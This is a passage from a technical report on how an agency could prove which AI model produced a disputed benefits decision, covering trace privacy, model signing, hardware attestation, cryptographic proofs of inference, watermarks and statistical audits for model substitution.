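The fields most useful for explaining an error are often the most sensitive. Without the text from span 2, nobody could find the misread word, but that text is a claimant's medical record. OpenTelemetry says logging software should not capture prompts, instructions or answers unless the user chooses to. For production systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access rules, and putting only a reference in the trace. The benefits office already has the scans in its claim file, so the trace needs only their hash.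 The office would have to store the extracted text, which exists nowhere else.

Encryption allows finer control over what an auditor can read. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. This protection depends on the operator's cooperation, because a court could demand the higher-level key that opens a whole batch. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can erase old text but keep its hashes, and the chain still verifies. A hash hides a medical file well, but anyone can work out a one-word answer by hashing "approved" and "denied" and comparing the results.

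Erasing records can remove evidence that investigators need. If the office erased the extracted text after a year, the trace would still prove that the log listed the small model's March 3 snapshot, but it would no longer contain evidence that the extraction model had changed the doctor's meaning. The office would know which model ran but probably not which one caused the result. Some laws set minimum periods for keeping records, which limits how early an agency can erase them.

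Even a log without any text can reveal private information, because a router chooses a model based on what the request contains, so its choice is a clue to the topic. Chen analyzed 1.7 million real chatbot requests. When the router RouteLLM was set to send half of ordinary requests to the strong model, it sent harassment and self-harm requests there 19 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. The gap was 31 points for medical requests, though the labels for those requests failed the study's accuracy check.

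An observer with 20 of each person's routing records could partly separate people who often asked medical questions from those who never did. Given one person from each group, the observer could tell which was which about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. An employer could try this on its own staff. The risk is probably lower in the benefits system, where every claim is medical, than on a platform like GenAI.mil, where staff ask about many subjects.

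The most successful defense Chen tested sends the same share of requests on each topic to the strong model, after adjusting for length. It lowered benchmark accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but it requires a classifier to label each request's topic, and with a lightweight classifier it removed only half of the gap. Limiting who can read the log is simpler. In OpenRouter's organization accounts, every member can see which models all the others used, and when.

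Routing records are often available already. Of the eleven systems Chen surveyed, at least six can record the caller, the time and the model without storing any text. Amazon's cloud does so by default for standard model calls and keeps the history for 90 days, but it logs the model requested rather than the one that answered. An agency could therefore take on the privacy risk of a routing log and still lack the field it most needs for attribution.

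Secrecy raises a similar conflict because suppliers don't want to publish their routers' scoring formulas or the limits that trigger their safety filters. Schmalbach proposes showing different readers different amounts of detail and marking each hidden field with the reason it is hidden. A user might see only "fallback used", while an auditor would see the full receipt. But even the full receipt leaves out router scores, and the office needed the score and threshold to discover that a cost setting had decided which model handled the claim. An agency that wants those numbers would have to run its own router or negotiate for them.

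Storage becomes expensive mainly when logs include full text, images or very large volumes of traffic. Scans at half a megabyte per page would add 20 gigabytes to the office's 4 megabytes of records for June. Operators of busy services often save money by keeping only a sample of traces. Sampling works well for measuring speed and error rates, but if the integrator kept a random tenth of its traces, about 900 of June's 1,000 claims would have no trace.

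## How can it be proved that a particular model was running?

The trace of the June 9 denial lists small-2026-03-03 as the model that wrote the draft, but the only evidence for this is the supplier's own report. Having the supplier sign its replies would help only a little. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) dismisses a signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect", though a signature would stop the supplier from later denying what it had reported.

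Stronger evidence exists, at very different prices:

| Evidence | What it can prove | Whom the office must trust | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | This file is the one the developer released | The developer, and whoever checks the file before loading it | Hashing the file |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded known software | The chipmakers and the software's authors | About 1–3% of speed if well configured |
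| Commitment that someone rechecks | These weights fit this text | Whoever reruns the model | A few kilobytes per reply, plus a fast rerun |
| Cryptographic proof | An integer version of these weights produces this text | The proof system and the software that checks it | About 40 to 95 times the normal computing |

In the benefits case, the small and large models come from different suppliers, although cloud company A runs both. Each supplier would have to agree separately to any of these methods.

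### Signed model files and build records

A large model usually consists of many files. Signing tools hash each file, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest. Anyone with a copy of the model can recompute the hashes and compare them with the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a standard tool for this in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool handles models of any format and size, and that signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that manages keys for them. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore also records signatures in a public log. A developer who watches the log can notice a signature that someone else made in the developer's name.

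NVIDIA already signs every model in its NGC catalog, and its *Model Signature Verification* explains how customers can check the signatures themselves.

Signing a model can confirm that an application uses exactly the model its developers created (Google, 2025), but only if the application checks the signature when it loads the model and the person asking trusts that it did. The signature also doesn't necessarily include the model's version. In June 2025, OpenSSF still listed model version and training data among the details it hoped to add to the signing format.

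Build provenance covers how the file was made, and two open standards from ordinary software development apply to it. The in-toto project defines a format for signed statements about a file, with the file identified by its hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses such statements to record which build system produced a file and from what inputs. Its higher levels require protection against tampering by the people who started the build.

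A provenance statement for the extraction model could link the hash 9f2c... to the hash of open-document-reader 1.0 and to the fine-tuning data. If a build service outside the integrator's control signed the statement, it would be better evidence of the model's origins than the integrator's own entry in the AI SBOM.

The office could ask the integrator for signed copies of the extraction and filter models, but it has no files for the hosted small and large models, so it can't check those the same way. Even a valid signature on the March 3 snapshot would not show whether that file or another file on the same servers handled the claim.

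### From a chip's measurement to a receipt

Hardware attestation moves the check to the machine where the model runs. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's operator can't read or alter what is inside. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the current arrangement for large models, in which an Intel processor and NVIDIA graphics chips (GPUs) each produce a signed report. A design that ends in a receipt for one draft could work like this:

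1. The processor hashes the software that it loads at startup. This hash is the measurement.
2. That software hashes the weights as it loads them and compares the result with the supplier's signed manifest.
3. The software creates a signing key that never leaves the protected memory.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the matching public key and a random number that the office has just sent, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The GPU signs its own report.
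5. The office checks both signatures against the chipmakers' certificates, and the measurement against the value for software that an auditor has inspected.
6. For each claim, the software uses its key to sign the hashes of the weights, the instructions, the input and the draft.

Steps 1 to 5 establish what was running on the machine, but only step 6 ties it to a particular draft. Many descriptions of attestation leave out step 6. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that includes it. The design's signed "proof of inference" covers the model, the system prompt, the inputs and the output together, so changing any of them invalidates the signature.

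The chip's signature does not guarantee that the software reports the right model. If the inspected program had a bug that made it sign the small model's hash while running another model, every receipt would be valid but name the wrong model. Software updates also change the measurement, so somebody has to keep the old measurements, as with old AI SBOMs, and the code they correspond to.

Protection slows a model only slightly when the software is tuned for it. Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-parameter model with and without protection on the same machine and found a slowdown of about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With standard, untuned software, the slowdown was 30 to 40%. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but note that NVIDIA has independently reported low single-digit overhead. They didn't measure how long attestation takes, and they assumed the hardware was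 secure.

The hardware's security is the main concern. Song lists what a customer has to trust: the chipmaker's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like). NVIDIA's stated protections for its H100 chip exclude sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Cloud company A physically holds the machines, so an attack by a determined insider there would be the hardest to rule out. The hardware seems adequate for the more likely problem of an undisclosed model switch to save money.

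The availability of hardware attestation is uneven. noze considers it usable now for showing an auditor that a model ran in a controlled environment. The examples noze lists include a working service, Google's Private AI Compute, and a 2025 sketch from Anthropic. Song points out that a protocol built on confidential-computing GPUs doesn't carry over to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) avoids the need for special GPUs by having a small protected program check results from an ordinary GPU, but this is a research design.

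The customer can't add any of this alone because, as Cai and colleagues note, the supplier has to adopt it. An agency that gets only the kind of reply shown in USAi's manual has nothing to verify.

### Commitments that someone can recheck

A supplier can also record a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations that anyone with the same weights can later check. An ordinary hash would not work, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on the chip and the order of operations.

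*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a fingerprint that tolerates rounding. For every token, a model computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Every 32 tokens, TOPLOC takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer, because rounding disturbs large values least. It encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. Storing all the last-layer activations for those 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes in an 8-billion-parameter model.

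To check a reply, the checker feeds the request and the finished reply through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the reply one token at a time. The checker then compares the new activations with the stored ones and accepts small differences. In tests on three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, including when the checker used a different type of GPU.

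A draft at the benefits office's limit of 800 tokens would need 25 fingerprints, or about 6.5 kilobytes. The method also avoids replay's problem with randomness, because it tests the wording the claimant received.

The checker needs the weights, and the office doesn't have them for the small or large model. An independent laboratory could hold them under a confidentiality agreement, but if the supplier did the rechecking, the office would again be relying on the supplier's word. The extraction model is easier to check, since the integrator has the weights file and could give an auditor a copy.

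A supplier can also cheat by writing the reply with a cheap model and then passing it through the expensive one, which Song calls laundering. The expensive model's activations would be genuine, so a check of activations alone would probably accept them. To catch this, the checker also has to test whether the expensive model would plausibly have chosen those words.

Another approach uses commitments to check a small part of the computation instead of rerunning it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the supplier commits to every intermediate value, then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification about 12. zkLLM, an older full proof system, took 388 seconds to prove the same model's computation. The newer method's proof is larger, at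 about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and it gives weaker assurance because the rest of the computation is not checked.

### Cryptographic proofs of a model's output

A full cryptographic proof lets a checker verify which model produced a reply without having the weights or trusting the supplier's hardware. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights. It then sends each reply with a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the request. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

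It may seem odd that anyone could check billions of multiplications without repeating them. Most systems for large models use a technique called sumcheck, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe as turning a sum of 2ⁿ terms into n short rounds. A tiny example has two rounds. Suppose the supplier claims that

g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1

adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

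- The supplier adds up the cases for y and sends what is left, h(x) = 7x + 2. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 2 + 9 = 11, then picks a random x, say 5. This gives h(5) = 37.
- The supplier sends k(y) = g(5, y) = 15y + 11. The checker confirms that k(0) + k(1) = 11 + 26 = 37, then picks a random y, say 4. This gives k(4) = 71.
- The checker computes g(5, 4) directly and also gets 71, so it accepts.

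If the supplier had claimed 12, it would have had to send a false line in place of 7x + 2. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random x from billions of possibilities would almost certainly expose the difference in a later step. A sum of a billion terms would take only about 30 rounds. The entries of a matrix product are sums of this kind, and matrix products make up most of a model's computation.

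Two systems from late 2026 show the progress made on such proofs. Anthropic presented its FlashProve prototype in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for open-weight models and compares it with FlashProve. The FlashProve figures below come from *Sable* and from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

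| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Text length | 1,024 tokens | Up to 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
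| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What one proof covers | By default, one token | The whole reply, including sampling and stopping |

The overhead multiples have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. Proving has become much faster, though. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of FlashProve's test model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

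The row on coverage matters a lot for a benefits letter. FlashProve's default proof establishes only which token the model would most likely have written next after a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser test. A reply that someone had cut short would still pass, so the proof would not reveal, for example, that a letter had lost its final instructions on how to appeal.

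Both systems also prove an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic is too irregular for exact proofs. Sable's version of one Qwen model picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's differs from its original at 7 to 9% of positions. On two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, Sable's versions of two newer models scored within two points of the originals. A supplier would still have to serve the integer version to customers. Otherwise, the proof would be about a slightly different model from the one that wrote the letter.

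Song tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the calculations the server actually made. The system catches a supplier that sends a whole request to a cheaper model. But at its default settings, a supplier could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without failing the check, and changing "eligible" to "ineligible" takes only a token or two. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work and would still allow one altered word. The largest complete model in Song's main tests had only 4 billion parameters.

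The benefits office could probably afford the proofs. Solberg prices a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving all 1,000 of June's drafts would cost $64 if each fitted within that length. But forty pages of records at about 500 tokens a page come to 20,000 tokens, more than either system has handled. On a platform like GenAI.mil, with half a million near-daily users, multiplying the computing bill by 40 would be unaffordable. A supplier could instead prove only disputed replies, provided it had served a provable version of the model and kept the request, the random seed and the old weights.

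A proof made months later would show that the March 3 snapshot produces this draft from this claim, but not what ran on June 9. Song is explicit that such proofs aren't meant to show that. This limitation hardly matters for a letter of several hundred words, since another model would be very unlikely to write the same text. It does matter for the filter model's one-word verdict, because many models would give the same answer.

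The commitment needs checking too. If a supplier published the fingerprint of a compressed model under the full model's name, every later proof would still be valid. Constantin reports that outside evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm they are testing the model customers get. In the benefits case, this check would connect the committed weights to published test results. The commitment could also replace the "Unknown" hash in the AI SBOM without exposing the weights.

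None of these systems is a finished product. Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress". Its team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Attestable, a commercial system, has a self-reported speed of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. As of August 12, noze had found no public way to rerun Attestable's tests and no description of its proof system, so outsiders couldn't assess that claim.

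### Content credentials and watermarks

Content credentials and watermarks label the output but don't document the computation that produced it. Suppliers use them mainly to help people recognize AI-made material. Under the content credentials standard, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a program attaches a signed record to a file. The record contains a hash of the content and lists the tool that made it and any later edits. Credentials are mainly used for images and video, but a PDF letter can carry them too, although printing it removes the record. The benefits letter's record would probably list the integrator's drafting software. The integrator could choose to add the snapshot and the routing path, but the only evidence for these would again be the integrator's own claim.

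A text watermark survives printing because it is carried by the choice of words. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each token, and the model slightly favors the "green" half. Someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens. In 200 tokens of unwatermarked text, about 100 would be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that average, and chance would produce it less than once in 50,000 texts.

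Cai and colleagues point out that one watermark may cover several models from the same supplier, so it can't confirm a model's identity. It could still help in the benefits case, where the small and large models come from different suppliers. A watermark from the small model's supplier would strongly suggest that the small model wrote the draft, but it wouldn't distinguish the March 3 snapshot from its successor. The office would also need the supplier's detector, and a caseworker who rewrote most of the letter would erase the watermark.

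### Does a receipt from each model cover the router's choice?

If both suppliers issued perfect receipts, the small model's receipt would prove that it wrote the draft, and there would be no receipt from the large model's supplier. But the office still wouldn't know why the router had picked the small model.

The integrator could also send a claim to both models, keep the draft it preferred and discard the other along with its receipt. The office would see one genuine receipt and assume that only one model had run.

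The router therefore needs a receipt of its own, and a hash chain should link all the receipts:

| Receipt | What it covers | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Extraction model 2.1, the scans, the extracted text | None |
| Routing | Router 5, the models available, score 0.05, threshold 0.07, choice of "small" | Extraction receipt |
| Draft | March 3 snapshot, instructions revision 14, manual pages, the draft | Routing receipt |
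| Filter | Filter 1.4, its verdict | Draft receipt |

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes one link of this kind. A second model checks whether the first model's output leaks private information, and its signed verdict includes the first model's receipt. This proves which model gave the verdict and which output it checked. The benefits office's filter could work the same way. The first version of Song's system excludes material from other models, such as outside classifiers, but Song notes that each could have its own commitment.

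Routing is technically one of the easier steps to cover, because routers tend to be small and comparing a score with a threshold takes almost no computing. The integrator could run its gateway in protected hardware and have it sign a routing receipt before calling any model. Each receipt would carry a serial number, so a discarded receipt would leave a gap in the sequence. To rule out a second, hidden call, an auditor would have to inspect the gateway's code and confirm that requests had no other way to reach the suppliers.

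A bought-in router could be harder to cover with receipts. The sample reply from Microsoft's router, for example, has no score for the integrator to put in the receipt. The chain would also break whenever the router picked a model whose supplier issued no receipts. If only the small model had receipts, the office would have good evidence for the 700 claims that model handled in June, but only log entries for the other 300, which probably include many of the hardest cases.

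A complete chain for the June 9 claim would start with a valid receipt for the extraction model's mistake, proving that version 2.1 read the doctor's scanned note and produced "able to stand".

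## Can a model be identified from its outputs alone?

An agency without hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof can still examine the text that the service returned. An auditor can often tell from a few hundred outputs whether a service is delivering the model it advertises. A single output is much weaker evidence, because different models can write similar text and one model's text can vary.

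### Asking a model its name

A model can name itself correctly only if its training or its system prompt supplied the right name. Training data often include text that other companies' models wrote, which may explain some wrong answers. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, questioned 16 models indirectly about their identity, through stories, hypothetical situations and images. MiniMax-M2.5 misidentified itself in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The questions were meant to confuse the models, so these rates overstate the errors an ordinary user would see. The rates can also change quickly between versions, as when Kimi's fell from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6.

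When a model is asked to identify itself, even a correct answer is usually too vague to identify a snapshot. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but never their exact model name. When Cai and colleagues asked open models about their size or compression, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. A system prompt can also override the answer. Telling three other companies' models "You are LLaMA" made all of them much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

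In a multi-model system, the question "Which model are you?" may not reach the model that produced the output. The question is short and easy, so the benefits office's router would probably send it to the small model, even if the caseworker was asking about a letter the large model had drafted.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

A statistical audit relies on a model's behavior rather than any name given in its outputs. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, such as open weights run on the auditor's own computer. The auditor then tests whether both sets of outputs could have come from one distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities.

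In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a test of this kind, called model equality testing. It uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two outputs from the trusted copy P, y and y′ are two outputs from the service Q, k measures how similar two outputs are, and E means the average. The formula adds the average similarity among P's outputs to the average similarity among Q's outputs, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. Cai and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions where two outputs have the same token.

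Suppose the only possible outputs are "approve" and "deny". The trusted copy approves 80% of the time and the service 60%. Two outputs from the trusted copy match 68% of the time, two from the service 52%, and one from each 56%. The result is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the service also approved 80% of the time, all three match rates would be 68% and the result would be zero.

Even two samples from the same model differ a little by chance, so the auditor needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. The auditor usually mixes all the outputs, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the MMD, repeating the whole process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the trusted copy.

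This test often fails to detect compressed models. Cai and colleagues mixed outputs from 8-bit versions of two large Llama models with outputs from the originals. When 20% of the outputs came from a compressed version, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, it detected fewer than a fifth of substitutions even when every output came from the compressed version.

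*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor generates 100 replies from the trusted copy and scores all 101 by how unlikely their words are under the genuine model. The service's reply gets a rank between 0 and 1. A rank of 0.97 means it is less likely than 97 of the trusted copy's replies. If the service uses the genuine model, the ranks should be spread evenly, with about ten of the 100 above 0.9. A large excess at either end suggests a different model.

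The prompts come from real conversations, so they look like ordinary traffic. The test was better than MMD at detecting most 4-bit versions and hidden system prompts, but it also missed nearly all 8-bit substitutions.

### Honest services can look different

Zhu and colleagues also tested commercial services. The rank test flagged a Llama model at two hosts in 96% and 99% of trials, compared with 9% when the researchers ran the same model on a different chip. These results show that the hosts' outputs differed from the trusted copy's, but not why. MMD flagged a Mistral model in every trial because its host left out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

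A host can legitimately change a model's outputs by setting a different temperature, excluding unlikely tokens, penalizing repeated words, adding a system prompt or storing the weights less precisely. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared providers of the same open-weight model in pairs and could tell the two providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to compression and serving software. An auditor who treated every difference as proof of a substituted model would accuse many hosts that were running the right one.

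*API-TAIL* tries to separate honest variation from substitution. It assumes that an honest setting affects all of a service's replies in a similar way, whereas occasional substitution leaves individual replies that look out of place. The test has four steps:

1. It measures how surprising each reply is to the genuine model. A token with probability p has a surprise of −log p, so unlikely tokens count for more.
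2. It calculates z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation for each reply.
3. It chooses a single temperature that brings the sum of these z scores as close to zero as possible, which removes most differences that affect every reply.
4. It counts the replies that still have a z score above 3. If there are more than the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations, it flags the service.

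The researchers collected 143,955 responses from services offering two open-weight models and from six possible substitutes. They classified 26 services as honest based on documentation and a short test, so the services' honesty is partly an assumption. None of the 26 had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and used two to eight minutes of time on a graphics chip.

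When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types. In the other three, the rates were 0%, 33% and 42%, and the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model. The test is therefore weakest at telling successive versions apart. An agency would need to do this to find out whether an alias had been switched to a different version.

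The result also depends on which settings the auditor expects an honest provider to use. When the researchers left repetition penalties off their list of these settings, the test flagged one model developer's own service 27% of the time. It also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. An auditor testing USAi's chat tool, which adds its own instructions, could get a similar false alarm.

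Substitution is harder to detect when a test allows for a larger number of honest settings. The researchers gave adapted versions of the rank test and model equality testing the same list of settings, and neither detected any of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison.

### Testing a closed model without its weights

The rank test and *API-TAIL* both need the genuine model's weights, which the developers of closed models don't provide. For these models, an auditor can use the developer's official service as the reference instead.

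*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge to identify it. Almost every model can answer easy questions, and models guess inconsistently on very obscure ones. Some questions fall in between, where one model gives the same answer each time, often a wrong one, while other models give different answers. For example, a model might always give the same incorrect height for a little-known lighthouse.

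The auditor first finds such questions through the official service, then repeats them to measure how often the model's answers change. Suppose the auditor allows for different answers on up to 15% of questions. If the suspect service's answers differ on 30 out of 100 questions, and the answers are independent, a service running the official model would differ that often in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

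Zhang, Zhang and Qin instead ask the model for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and each deviates from randomness in its own way, such as by choosing some digits too often. The test compares these patterns with those of a library of known models to identify the likely substitute and estimate what share of requests it answers. For substitutes in the library, the estimated share was off by about 0.04. This is a form of fingerprinting, which identifies a model by characteristic patterns in its outputs.

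| Test | Reference | Requests | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Open weights | 100 | 39–64% for 4-bit versions and 5–13% for 8-bit versions, averaged over all substitution rates | 6–9% on a different chip |
| *API-TAIL* | Open weights | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases, with 10% of requests substituted | At most 6.9% |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | A service known to be genuine | 80 | 85% on average, with 30% substituted, excluding hard-to-separate pairs | 1.7% |
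| Fang and colleagues | Official service | Varies | 155 of 155, with every request substituted | 0 of 16 |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the tests involved different substitutes. Complete replacement by another model is much easier to detect than occasional replacement by a closely related one. In simulations of partial substitution, Fang and colleagues detected it 95% of the time when a substitute answered as few as 15% of requests. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost them about $0.67 once they had prepared the questions.

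Comparing a model with its developer's official service can't show whether the official service is running the genuine model. The benefits office could compare the small model on cloud company A with the same model on its developer's own service. A difference would suggest that one of them had changed. But if the developer had switched both services to a cheaper model, their outputs would match.

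There is good evidence that some unofficial resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model offerings from three such resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test. Two of the services sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 offerings in a separate field test. These rates don't apply to USAi or GenAI.mil, which get their models through official channels.

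Passing a fingerprint test doesn't guarantee normal performance. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% for Google's official service. The researchers couldn't establish the cause.

False alarms matter more when substitution is rare. In controlled trials, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3% of services that had no substitution and missed 5% of substitutions. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 government services used a substitute. The test would correctly flag 95 services and wrongly flag 297, so about three-quarters of the flags would be false. An agency should repeat the test and ask the supplier for an explanation before treating a single flag as proof of a breach of contract.

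A dishonest supplier that recognizes test questions can send them to the genuine model, so passing an audit is weaker evidence than failing one.

### Why an audit rarely settles one decision

An audit can easily miss rare substitution. If a supplier uses a different model for a random 1% of requests, the chance that a sample of 200 contains none of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Most samples would contain one to four, too few for *API-TAIL*, which allows between five and eight unusual replies before it flags a service. A service that occasionally substitutes another model can therefore pass the audit, and the disputed denial could have come from the substitute.

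An audit can detect that a model was substituted without showing which decisions were affected. Suppose an audit correctly finds that a substitute answers 10% of the small model's requests. The substitute would then have handled about 70 of the 700 claims attributed to the small model in June. Without other information, the office couldn't tell which 70, so it might have to reopen all 700.

The letter's wording can improve the estimate if the auditor has the genuine model's weights. Suppose a test using those weights flags 30% of the substitute's letters as unusual, compared with 3% of the genuine model's. If the test flags the disputed letter, the chance that the substitute wrote it rises from 10% to about 53%. That may justify an investigation, but it is only slightly better than even odds. The test would also miss 70% of the substitute's letters.

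Writing style is more useful when there are only a few possible models and they are very different. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained classifier distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series with about 80% accuracy. But their own classifiers had only about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, in distinguishing a compressed model from the original.

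The benefits office could train a classifier on letters from its small, large and fallback models. Letters that follow the same instructions probably look more alike than ordinary chat, which would make the models harder to tell apart. Based on traffic totals, there was a 70% chance that the small model wrote the June 9 draft. If a classifier with 80% accuracy also picked the small model, the chance would rise to about 90%. This result could support a disputed log entry, but it would be little help in identifying which snapshot ran, and the method would fail if the caseworker had rewritten the letter.

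The router also complicates identification, because a system that legitimately uses several models can look as if it is substituting one for another. In June the small model handled 70% of the office's claims. An auditor who tested the whole system against the small model alone might flag the other 30%, even though the router was working as intended. To avoid this, Fang and colleagues fixed the provider and turned off fallbacks when they collected their reference answers.

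Testing each model separately solves that problem but leaves out the routing. Estimating the mix of models from test questions doesn't work well either, because the router assigns requests by content. A request for random digits would probably go to the small model every time, while a forty-page claim might not. The audit would then measure how the router handles test questions, which may be very different from how it handles claims.

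An audit also applies only to the period when it is run. One that began in July, after the complaint, would test the new snapshot behind the small model's alias. If the office had saved test results in the spring, it could have repeated the same questions every week and perhaps noticed the change in mid-June. But successive releases are the hardest to tell apart, so asking the supplier for the date of the change would be more reliable.

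### Why the same request can get different answers

Replay uses the actual request instead of test questions, so it seems better suited to attributing a single decision. However, the replayed output often differs from the original, even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives a widely cited explanation of why a model can produce different outputs from the same prompt. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first sum rounds away the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model performs a huge number of additions, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. The model then generates every later token from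 different text.

The order of additions changes because services process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its calculations differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, so two identical claims can get different letters if they arrive at different times.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model for a short biography of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The most common complete answer appeared only 78 times, so rerunning the prompt would have reproduced even that answer less than 8% of the time.

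The researchers then rewrote the key calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar option for SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

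Slower processing has limited the use of these methods. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), making one of eleven simultaneous requests deterministic cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why such methods are mostly used for debugging and verification. Newer designs try to reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) reports identical results for 32 prompts on each of three models, whether the prompts ran alone or together, though each answer was at most eight tokens long.

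*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that prompt caching can also change an answer, even when the server handles requests one at a time rather than in batches. The benefits office sends the same eligibility instructions with every claim, so its supplier could easily cache them. A replay would then need to reproduce the state of the cache as well as the request.

Differences in hardware and serving software can also change a model's outputs. Cai and colleagues compared several commercial services with their own copies of two open-weight models, using 100 prompts and always choosing the most likely token. No service's outputs exactly matched those of their own copies.

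### What a replay can prove

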